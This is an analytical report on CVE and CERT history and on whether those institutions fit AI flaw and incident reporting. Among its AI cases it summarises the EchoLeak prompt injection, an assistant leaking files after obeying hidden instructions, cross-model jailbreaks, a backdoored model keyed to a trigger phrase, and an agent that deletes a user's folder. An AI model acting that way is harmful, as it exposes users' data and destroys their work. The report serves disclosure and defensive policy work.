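# CVE and CERTs as precedents for AI incident reporting and response

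## What are CVE and the CERTs, and what problems were they built to solve?

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each publicly known security flaw in a computer product one shared name. A computer emergency response team (CERT, also CSIRT, for "computer security incident response team") is a group of specialists who receive security reports from a defined community, warn the people at risk and coordinate the repair. The first CERT was formed in 1988, and the CVE list began in 1999. People who want a registry of AI flaws, a database of AI incidents or an emergency team for AI often cite one or both as the model.

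CVE is a list of named flaws, while CERTs organise people to respond when something goes wrong. According to NIST, the US standards agency, neither MITRE, the non-profit company that runs the list, nor the organisations that assign the names help anyone to patch the flaws. The first CERT worked for more than ten years without such a list. The two institutions grew out of separate failures, the first of which unfolded over about two days.

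### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a self-copying program began to spread across the Internet, then a research network of some 60,000 computers. It became known as the Morris worm, after its author, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell. It got in through holes in two widely used programs: sendmail, which routes mail, and fingerd, which gives out information about a machine's users. It also guessed passwords and exploited a feature that let machines on a local network accept logins from each other without a password. The first reports came at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning the worm was in thousands of machines. It destroyed no files, but it kept copying itself until the machines were overloaded.

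The common estimate that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the network, is weak. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the number to press accounts. Someone at MIT had estimated that 10 per cent of MIT's machines were infected, and someone else had reportedly applied that share to the whole Internet, although the proportion of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Nobody could establish the true number, in part because no organisation was responsible for counting infections.

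The technical response was fast. Patches for the sendmail hole were on network bulletin boards by Thursday morning, a group at Berkeley had posted fixes for both holes by late that night, and most sites were clean by Friday evening. But communication between the people who had the fixes and the people who needed them was poor. Administrators who noticed the worm did not know whom to tell. Many disconnected their machines from the Internet, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from news of how to stop it. A Purdue researcher found that groups had duplicated each other's work and had been slow to share the results. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no UNIX expert on site, and staff there received conflicting fixes and struggled to tell which to trust. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) describes experts spreading the patches by email, by telephone and through an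 "old boy network" of UNIX wizards. Administrators without such contacts were harder to reach this way. Almost a month later, some sites had reportedly still not reconnected.

Besides poor coordination, GAO blamed lax passwords, part-time administrators and slow vendors, and a second round of break-ins that November and December supports this. The intruders used a hole in a file-transfer program for which Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was still waiting for one of its vendors to supply a fix. MITRE had patched many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found. The break-ins also showed that publishing a fix can tell attackers where the hole is, a dilemma that every later disclosure rule is meant to manage.

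### CERT/CC, FIRST and the ISACs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the Internet's forerunner, set up a response team within weeks. Its 13 December announcement (DARPA, 1988) placed the team's Coordination Center, now known as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In an emergency, the centre was to quickly connect experts, affected users and government authorities. Between emergencies, it was to be the place where the community brought vulnerabilities to be identified and repaired. It was also to maintain a list of contacts so that the next response would not depend on personal connections.

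DARPA's CERT served only the research users of the Internet. DARPA meant it as a prototype for other computer communities to imitate, reasoning that so many kinds of machine and network were in use that no single organisation could keep all the necessary expertise in-house. A community of experts would have to provide the solutions, and the centre would supply the mechanism. The centre was therefore small, and GAO found that it had a staff of five, with more than 100 outside specialists on call. It also had no authority over anyone. It could recommend a fix, but whether a site installed it depended on how much the site trusted the advice.

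Other communities imitated it, starting with the US Department of Energy, which began to set up its own team in February 1989. Each new team had its own funding, reporting requirements and constituency, which recreated the original coordination problem, this time between teams. According to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the teams struggled to work together across languages, time zones and differing standards, and a second major worm, the "Wank worm" of October 1989, exposed this weakness. FIRST began in 1990 so that the teams could coordinate with each other. Its members came to include university, commercial, government and military teams.

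By the late 1990s, worry about attacks had moved from research networks to banks, telephone companies and power grids. Private firms own most of these and are reluctant to tell a competitor or a regulator that someone has broken in. In a white paper on a presidential directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) promised to "strongly encourage" the owners to create an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), which would collect reports of attacks and weaknesses, remove the sensitive details and pass the rest on to industry and to a new warning centre at the FBI. The administration left the design to the private sector, but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a possible model, and a body with technical expertise and no regulatory or police role. It also ordered a study of the legal liability that companies might incur by sharing information.

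The white paper describes a single information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), but industry built one for each sector. Speaking for the Federal Reserve, Ferguson welcomed a Financial Services ISAC in October 1999 and linked it to the cooperation that banks and their regulators had developed while preparing for the year 2000 date change (*Statement of Roger W. Ferguson, Jr*, 1999). The telecommunications ISAC included government members. A third, for information technology, followed in January 2001. Its 19 founding companies included direct competitors such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Oracle (Commerce Department, 2001). Membership was voluntary. CERT/CC normally publishes a public advisory after working on a flaw, whereas an ISAC circulates information among its members.

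These bodies eased the information-sharing problem exposed by the 1988 Internet worm, but did not end it. *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), from Purdue University's security research centre, CERIAS, still lists information sharing among the worm's partly learned lessons, because some organisations refuse to disclose break-ins.

### One flaw, three names

The second failure was that by 1999 people had a good deal of information about vulnerabilities but no common way to index it. In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, Mann and Christey (1999) describe running into this problem at MITRE while trying to connect the security tools their company used.

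Mann and Christey's example is a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, which let an outsider reach files by guessing an identifier called a file handle. One commercial database listed it as "nfs-guess", a commercial scanning tool called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and CERT/CC covered it along with several other flaws in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Only a person who knew the subject and read all three descriptions could tell that they referred to the same flaw. The counts also differed. The scanner ran 13 checks for NFS problems, each citing the same six CERT advisories, while one database returned 20 entries on NFS and another returned four. They could not say how many NFS vulnerabilities there were or which tool covered the most.

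Translating directly between every pair of n databases requires maintaining n(n − 1)/2 mappings, which is 45 for ten databases and 1,225 for fifty. If every database maps to one shared list instead, ten databases need only ten mappings and fifty need fifty.

Mann and Christey proposed a deliberately minimal list. Each entry would have only a unique name and a description long enough to distinguish it from similar entries. They called this a "logical bridge" between databases that could continue to differ in every other way. They kept the entries minimal because they had tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected and had given up on doing it precisely. They also had a precedent in chemistry. Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements into a table, and chemists could use the list in the meantime.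 On this view, security specialists knew enough to list vulnerabilities long before they could agree on how to classify them.

Mann and Christey concede that matching two databases through a shared list may be less exact than matching them directly, because an entry in one database can cover several entries in the list or only partly overlap with one. The other difficulty was political. The most complete databases belonged to companies that restricted copying, so the new list had to be free for anyone to use. Mann and Christey also suspected that in the end only a single neutral authority could settle disputes over the list.

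MITRE published the list that September. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reported that security companies immediately announced products that used the list's names. It also quoted Bill Fithen, a senior analyst at CERT/CC, who called CVE "a scientific necessity".

### From a private report to a public record

Both institutions take part in coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling the supplier about a flaw first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a file-transfer program that many companies build into their products, and brings in CERT/CC. Under CERT/CC's procedure for reporters, the case runs roughly as follows.

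1. The researcher reports the hole to the supplier. If the supplier does not answer, or if the case involves too many suppliers for one person to handle, the researcher asks CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC checks the report and may decline it, for instance because the flaw is minor or staff are short.
2. If CERT/CC takes the case, it contacts the supplier and sets an embargo, a period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret. The default is 45 days.
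3. The supplier develops a patch and CERT/CC helps to test it if necessary. Where possible they pass it privately to the "downstream" companies that use the same code.
4. Someone assigns a CVE ID, a number such as CVE-1999-0067, made up of a year and a serial number. If the supplier has the authority to assign IDs, it goes first. Otherwise CERT/CC does it.
5. One or two weeks before the date, CERT/CC sends its draft advisory to the supplier and the researcher for comment.
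6. On the agreed day the advisories come out. Whoever assigned the ID publishes the CVE Record, the public entry that describes the vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then publishes its own entry, to which it adds details such as a severity score.

In the second step, under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC discloses a vulnerability to the public 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It introduced this rule in October 2000, reasoning that 45 days is already tight for a large company, and that researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication tend to publish on their own to force the supplier to act (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. But the researcher owns the information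 and may publish at any time, so the embargo depends on voluntary agreement.

CVE imposes no embargo. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) leave disclosure policy to the participants and cover who may assign an ID to a flaw, and how soon. A CNA is an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs and publish CVE Records within an agreed scope, which for a software company usually means its own products. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 510 CNAs from 42 countries in 2026. The CVE Program describes a hierarchy in which Roots manage groups of CNAs, two Top-Level Roots sit above the Roots, and the CVE Board sits at the top. The Top-Level Roots are MITRE and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the programme. ENISA has been a Root since November 2025 and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European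 Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026), hopes to become the third Top-Level Root in 2026 or early 2027.

The CNA whose scope best fits a flaw has the right of first refusal. This CNA is often the supplier, so the company responsible for a flaw is often the first to decide whether it counts as one. As a safeguard, the CNA has only 72 hours to respond once a flaw is public. If it declines or doesn't respond, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. That task often falls to a CNA of last resort. MITRE runs one, which accepts requests directly from discoverers when the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached. A CNA must publish the record within 72 hours of making the ID public, and preferably within 24.

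All three limits apply only after the flaw is public. Before then, a researcher whose supplier denies that a vulnerability exists has to use the programme's dispute procedure. CERT/CC's 45 days and CVE's 72 hours therefore do not overlap much, because CERT/CC's deadline is for making the flaw public, after which CVE's limits apply to naming it.

### Vulnerability, AI flaw, incident

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to violate its security policy. The sendmail hole is an example, since a stranger could use it to run a program on another person's computer.

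An AI flaw is a broader category than a vulnerability in CVE's sense. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy, written or unwritten, on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before any harm has happened. For example, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine to anyone who asks has an AI flaw, but it is less clear whether it also has a vulnerability that CVE would recognise.

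An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. If a user takes the dose and ends up in hospital, that is an incident. The Morris worm, which spread across the internet on the night of 2 November 1988, was also an incident.

A vulnerability in an AI system is easily confused with an AI-discovered vulnerability. The first is a weakness in the AI product itself. For example, an email assistant might obey instructions hidden in an incoming message and forward the user's files to a stranger. The second is a weakness that an AI model found in any kind of software, such as a twenty-year-old file server. CVE covers both, because its rules forbid a CNA to decide whether to assign an ID solely on the basis that the technology is AI. ENISA's warning that frontier models are accelerating the discovery of vulnerabilities refers to AI-discovered ones. That acceleration adds to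 CVE's workload, but it doesn't show how well CVE suits the failures of AI systems.

CVE lists vulnerabilities, not incidents, so it would cover only part of the worm case. Under today's rules, the holes in sendmail and fingerd would each get a CVE ID. The guessed passwords probably would not, because choosing a password carelessly is a user's habit, not a defect in the product. The worm itself could not get one, because the CVE Program does not allow CNAs to treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. CVE also has no entry for the event, including the disconnected laboratories and the disputed number of victims. A single vulnerability can lead to thousands of incidents or to none, so a list of vulnerabilities is not a count of incidents either.

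Proposals for AI that invoke CVE often don't separate vulnerabilities from incidents. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI problems and found that four of them, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, accept both. CERT/CC's form covers only vulnerabilities, and CISA's covers only security incidents. Even *FLARE-AI* describes a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, which is word for word how it describes a "hazard". The only difference it gives between the two is which profession uses the term. Its definition of a vulnerability omits CVE's requirement that someone be able to exploit the weakness.

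Flaws and incidents can share an intake form, since someone who has just seen a model misbehave should not have to learn a taxonomy before reporting it. The form that Longpre and colleagues built accepts every report and sorts it with a few questions at the start. The sorting matters because the two kinds of record need different information. A flaw record must identify the product, version and cause, and it stays useful for as long as anyone runs that version. An incident record must give the date, the people harmed and some evidence of what happened to them.

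## Can AI flaws and incidents be catalogued as CVE catalogues vulnerabilities?

CVE works reasonably well for a flaw in a product built around an AI model, but badly for a jailbreak that works on many models or for harm that nobody intended. The rules rarely forbid an ID in these harder cases, but leave the decision to the CNA, which is often the company that made the product.

### The tests in CVE's rules

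Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules for CNAs, in force since 25 August 2026, defines a vulnerability in two parts. The first is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, secrets leak, data change or a system stops working). The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon separates the two parts, and the rules do not specify whether a flaw must satisfy both or whether either is enough.

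The second half mentions neither exploitation nor an attacker, so it is close to the definition of an AI flaw.

Several further rules bear on AI cases:

| Rule | What it tells a CNA |
|---|---|
| 4.1.6 | Should not count the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection or exploit-mitigation technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability |
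| 4.1.8 | May count a product that someone has modified to make it malicious |
| 4.1.9 and 4.2.11 | Should give separate IDs to vulnerabilities that a supplier could fix independently of each other |
| 4.2.3 | Must not decide on the type of technology alone |
| 4.2.13 | Must give a single ID to products that share the vulnerable code; should give separate IDs if they do not share it, or if the CNA cannot tell |
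| 4.4.3 | Should assign an ID if a reasonable effort has not produced a clear decision |

In these rules, "must" is binding, "should" is a recommendation, and "may" leaves the choice to the CNA. Two CNAs can therefore both follow the rules and reach opposite decisions about the same AI flaw.

### Four AI cases

EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the easiest of the four. It is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of this kind in a production system, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click anything. Microsoft assigned it a CVE ID. According to GCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an unauthorised attacker could obtain information over a network. That is a loss of confidentiality,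 so the first half of the definition is enough to settle the case. Under rule 4.2.3, being AI or a cloud service does not disqualify the product.

The record gives little detail, though. Its one-sentence summary leaves out how the attack worked, and its version field contains only a dash because Microsoft runs the service and customers have no version to check. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, higher than NVD's 7.5, because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and include some tampering with data. In October 2025 Microsoft published a second record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), with the same title. Readers can't tell from the summaries whether the second leak came from a new flaw or a remaining part of the first, and the rules allow a new ID in either case.

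Prompt injection fits CVE better when people install the software themselves. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program, identifies the vulnerable function, the affected versions (up to 2.52.0) and the fixed version (2.53.0), so users know to upgrade. CVE Records cite weakness types from a list called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). In mid-November 2026, this record was one of 29 that cited the CWE type for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. More prompt injections than that must have CVE IDs, because the EchoLeak record cites a more general type.

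A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose one jailbreak works on models from five companies. It leaks no data and takes down no system, so it does not meet the first half of the definition. Whether it meets the second half depends on whether a ban on, say, instructions for making nerve gas is a security policy or only a content policy, and CVE's rules do not settle that. Even if the ban is a security policy, rule 4.1.6, which covers imperfect detection and exploit mitigation, probably excludes the jailbreak. Output filters are plainly an imperfect detection technique, but it is less clear that refusal training, which is also imperfect, counts as "detection" or "exploit mitigation". The CVE Program's AI Working Group seems to have leaned the same way. *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post by Keller for a security company, reports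 the group's early view that prompt injections which amount to bypassing detection should generally get no ID, while those that expose personal data could get one.

If a CNA did want to number the jailbreak, counting rule 4.2.13 would recommend five IDs, because the five models presumably do not share code. The jailbreak would then lack the common name that CVE was invented to provide. Within one model, however, a CNA that cannot tell whether two wordings of a jailbreak are independently fixable should give them a single ID. A useful registry of jailbreaks would need one name for the technique, with the affected models listed under it.

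A model file with a planted backdoor is a better candidate. Suppose someone takes an open model, retrains it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and uploads it under the original name. The file is easy to identify, and users can be told to stop using it. Rule 4.1.8 allows an ID for this but doesn't require one, so a CNA can decline. If the uploader built the model to be malicious from the start, nobody has modified a product, and the file looks more like general-purpose malicious code, which cannot have an ID. A backdoor that researchers planted as a demonstration cannot have one either. It is also unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, count as "code". If they do, one ID would cover the backdoored model and every later model that inherited the vulnerable weights.

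In the last case, which has no attacker, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and the agent deletes everything in it. The event is an incident, so it cannot have an ID, but the condition that caused it might. The deletion harmed availability, but nobody exploited anything, so the first half of the definition does not apply. The second half could apply if the agent broke a restriction set by the user or the product. Rule 4.1.3 could also apply, because it recommends treating default settings as vulnerabilities if they produce surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. If the agent came with permission to delete files without asking, a CNA could assign an ID to that default and the supplier could change it. If the permission was reasonable and the model misread the request, it is hard to see what the record would describe.

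### NVIDIA's argument for leaving models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that almost every CVE proposed for a model describes one of three things. The first is an ordinary flaw in the software that loads or serves the model, so the CVE ID belongs to that software. The second is a supply-chain problem, such as tampered weights, which other security mechanisms track better. The third is a statistical property of the model, such as memorising training data or giving wrong answers to manipulated inputs. NVIDIA argues that this is not a vulnerability, because the model is performing inference as designed.

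NVIDIA draws a comparison with SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into, for example, a web form. The database executes the commands correctly, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on. NVIDIA would therefore ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model for a CVE ID to help anyone fix it. It answers no to both in almost all cases, but says a deliberately backdoored model may deserve an ID.

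NVIDIA paraphrases only the first half of CVE's definition. Its argument is weaker against the second half, which covers behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, because a behaviour can do that even if it is exactly what the designer intended. Under CVE's rules, insecure defaults and old cryptographic algorithms that faster computers have made unsafe can receive IDs, even though both work as designed. The rules also recommend assigning an ID whether or not a fix exists. Even under the first half, a model that recites private records from its training data has harmed confidentiality.

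The SQL comparison is imperfect because developers can reliably keep data separate from commands in a database query, whereas CWE notes that a language model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from others. CVE rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own ID. If there is none, all the products share a single ID. So NVIDIA is right about where the ID goes only if developers can build a safe application on a model that follows injected instructions, perhaps by restricting what the assistant may read and send. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak suggests that developers can at least close individual leaks.

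NVIDIA's practical argument is stronger. All models are susceptible to jailbreaks, so assigning an ID to one model's susceptibility would give users nothing to act on. The lack of a patch also causes problems before a flaw is made public. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that a workshop discussed at length how the "unpatchability" of AI vulnerabilities affects the embargo in coordinated disclosure.

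### How companies and the CVE Program decide in practice

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and its policy is narrower than the rules require. The policy, published in November 2025, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate safety channels (OpenAI, 2025). The company generally assigns IDs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not to "server-side issues", which are on its own machines. A vulnerability like EchoLeak in ChatGPT would therefore probably have no ID. Keller mentions seven ChatGPT issues that could leak personal data as examples of the kind that typically doesn't get one.

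Microsoft and Google, by contrast, have begun to publish IDs for cloud vulnerabilities that require no action from customers (CVE Board, 2024). OpenAI's policy may also conflict with rule 4.2.3, which says that a decision cannot rest solely on the type of technology and lists cloud services as one such type, although the word "generally" in the policy leaves room for exceptions. Once a flaw is public, however, such a policy counts as a refusal, so a Root must still consider the case.

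Many AI companies lack even a restrictive disclosure policy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64 per cent had a channel for disclosing vulnerabilities, while 18 per cent explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

The CVE Program set out to give CNAs clearer guidance. Its AI Working Group grew out of informal meetings. Minutes from the CVE Program (2024) show that it still had no charter in August 2024. That December, a CVE Board member called for guardrails, warning that outside organisations might otherwise shape what CVE covers in AI. The group began a playbook for deciding which AI problems should get IDs. The Board was told to expect a first draft for review in May 2025, but later minutes from the CVE Board (2025) put the date at July.

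The Board reviewed a draft of the playbook on 1 October. According to the minutes (CVE Board, 2025), the draft focused on prompt injection and on bugs in how software loads model files. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the need to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

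No final version seems to have followed. The August 2026 rules do not list a playbook among the other documents to consult, and they mention AI only in the ban on basing decisions on the type of technology. They also clarify rule 4.1.6 on bypassing imperfect defences, which would affect jailbreaks, but the revision history does not link the change to AI. The CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI that July, but it was about vulnerabilities discovered by AI.

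The working group had also proposed tagging AI-related records. Without tags, anyone who wants to count these records must first classify them. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to do this for 2021 to 2025.

### Catalogues and schemes built for AI

CVE's gaps matter more because they affect common cases. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that content safety problems dominate reported AI incidents, while companies' disclosure policies and academic research concentrate on technical flaws. Several projects have tried to cover more kinds of problems, and they have borrowed different parts of CVE.

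The most literal proposal is a thought experiment by Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2020). They considered what would happen, from discovery through to response, if flaws in machine-learning algorithms and in particular trained models received ordinary CVE IDs. One benefit they expected was better communication, because academics knew of many flaws in algorithms but had no clear channel to the people running the systems.

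Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which Cattell and Ghosh proposed in 2024, keeps a CVE-like process but covers more kinds of problems. According to *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), it would adjudicate AI flaws in general, including those that involve no adversary or vulnerability. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose would qualify, and in principle so would the jailbreak and the agent that deletes files. It too is a framework rather than a database, so it has no entries to count.

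Bieringer and colleagues limit their own scheme to security. They borrow the idea of a unique label from CVE and propose a governing body modelled on the CNAs. The scheme has one kind of entry for vulnerabilities in AI systems and another for AI security incidents, and each entry can link to several of the other kind. A vulnerability entry describes the model, its intended use and its supply chain. An incident entry covers the defences in place, the attacker's intent and the harm. This separation avoids the confusion between flaws and incidents that affects many AI proposals, but the scheme leaves out agents for now and treats events without an attacker as fundamentally different. It would therefore not cover the deleted folder, which involved an agent and no attacker.

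The evidence that people can apply the scheme consistently is encouraging but limited. Three of its designers tagged the same five incidents, and their average agreement was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags coders share divided by the number of different tags they used. They disagreed most about harm. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55. Some early reviewers found the form bureaucratic, or said companies would not want to share some of the information it covered. The scheme was nonetheless chosen in late 2025 as the basis for a standard at ETSI, a European standards body.

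The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database are working catalogues, each with more than 1,500 entries in July 2026, according to Bieringer and colleagues. AVID is closer to CVE, numbering its entries by year and serial number and linking to CVE. Each entry describes a way AI systems fail. For example, 2023-V004 covers malware detectors that attackers bypassed. AVID also accepts ethical problems that CVE would not. In the AI Incident Database, which McGregor described in 2021, each entry describes an event, such as a case of search engine poisoning (number 88). This database borrows little from CVE beyond unique numbers and does not link to it, but the deleted folder incident would fit naturally there. Both databases draw on research papers and media reports and do not take submissions from the companies involved, so they omit flaws and incidents that nobody has written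 about.

A catalogue's size is a poor guide to how complete it is. The OECD's incident monitor had more than 16,600 entries that July, about eleven times as many as either database. Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a project that modelled even its name on CVE's, had 136. Only four of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared link to CVE. Mann and Christey had the same difficulty with NFS vulnerabilities in 1999.

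## Who could coordinate the response to an AI incident, as CERTs do for computer security?

No organisation does for AI as a whole what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. Each AI developer receives reports, arranges fixes and warns the public about its own products. Whoever finds a problem usually has to tell everyone else.

CERT/CC already handles some AI problems. Longpre and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Householder and colleagues at CERT/CC, write that CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE have begun to fit AI vulnerabilities into their normal work. CERT/CC's guide to disclosure suggests that some of its older experience applies to AI. Its staff first listed a set of difficulties for the "Internet of Things", everyday devices with a network connection, and later concluded that many of them also arise with machine-learning systems. A researcher who finds an email assistant leaking files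 can therefore report it to CERT/CC, but one who finds a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose probably can't, because CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities.

### Taking in reports and passing them on

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's.

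The forms also differ widely in the information they collect. One of OpenAI's has four required fields, while CISA's has 18 to 20. Shorter forms get more reports but less useful ones, and even long forms often leave out what developers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they must know the model's version, the product through which the user accessed the model and the user's location, but most forms collect only the model's name. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms have a field for whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, which recipients need to know to decide what to handle first.

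Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations in some way. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on models from five companies may therefore have to report it to each company separately.

The form that Longpre and colleagues built is meant to replace all five. It works roughly like this:

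1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form refers the reporter to the proper authorities and goes no further, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime.
2. The reporter fills in at least six fields and at most about 30, depending on the earlier answers.
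3. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests recipients. If the report names a model, the suggestions include its developer, along with relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases.
4. The reporter picks from the list, and the software sends the report to each recipient. It keeps no copy, and a reporter who prefers to handle everything alone can download the report instead.

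This solves finding the right addresses but leaves most of the CERT's job undone, since nobody sets a common embargo for the five companies, chases the one that doesn't answer or tests the fixes. CERT/CC could do that work for some reports, as it helped develop the form and is one of the possible recipients. In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, Lauren McIlvenny of CERT, a co-author of *FLARE-AI*, describes the form as a place for AI researchers to learn how AI flaws fit into coordinated disclosure. She also expects these researchers to change the security field where it needs changing.

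There is no evidence yet that the form speeds up repairs. Security researchers tried prototypes on real flaws they had found earlier, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring the form's effect on reporting rates and response times to future work.

### Fixing the flaw and warning people

Fixing a flaw in a hosted model is mostly up to the developer, because only the developer can change the model, and it can do so for all users at once. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can release a better version but cannot recall the old one. Warnings matter more for downloaded models and for flaws that have no reliable fix. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that disclosures about machine learning mainly inform suppliers and should do more to inform users. It also recommends that they include working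 demonstrations of the attack more often. A company can usually tell whether its ordinary software is vulnerable by checking the version, without attacking it, but machine-learning systems are more likely to be tailored to each user, so a version check may not work.

A vulnerability in an AI product can go into an ordinary security advisory. To learn about other AI flaws, the public depends on developers' announcements, the press and researchers. Longpre and colleagues complain that many researchers simply post their jailbreaks on social media.

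### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share "AI-security threat information" across critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, and would probably deal with AI-assisted phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. In February 2026 the plan for the center was still a draft memo with no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that Nick Andersen of CISA said at the time that the government did not want to build something too similar to what private companies already had.

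*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a paper by the information technology industry's information sharing and analysis center (IT-ISAC), argues that AI doesn't need its own ISAC. AI is one of many tools attackers use, it argues, and nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats, know their own industries and have trusted channels to the government, so the government could start sharing what it knows with them today. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument is good for attacks carried out with AI. It is weaker for attacks on AI systems, because a few developers hold the relevant knowledge, and it does not address failures that involve no attacker.

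The US government already has a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch that July, saying that it had begun to take in vulnerabilities, rank them by priority and coordinate scanning. It is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that it coordinates "AI discovered vulnerability and patching". AI developers and operators of essential services are to share the vulnerabilities that AI models find. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that developers of open-source models also take part, though Cairncross did not name them.

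That is close to a CERT's work, but Gold Eagle lacks the rules that make CERT/CC's process predictable. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement did not say how long findings stay inside the group, whether a software company may warn customers outside it, or whether anyone must write or install a patch. CERT/CC's 45-day default settles the first question for its own cases. It is also unclear how Gold Eagle will affect CISA's disclosures.

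| Body | Attacks on AI systems | AI-discovered vulnerabilities | AI that misbehaves without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Yes, if there is a vulnerability | Yes, like any others | Only if there is a vulnerability |
| IT-ISAC | Focuses on attackers who use AI | No special role | No |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Probably | Possibly | Not part of its stated purpose |
| Gold Eagle | Not mentioned | Yes, its main purpose | Not mentioned |

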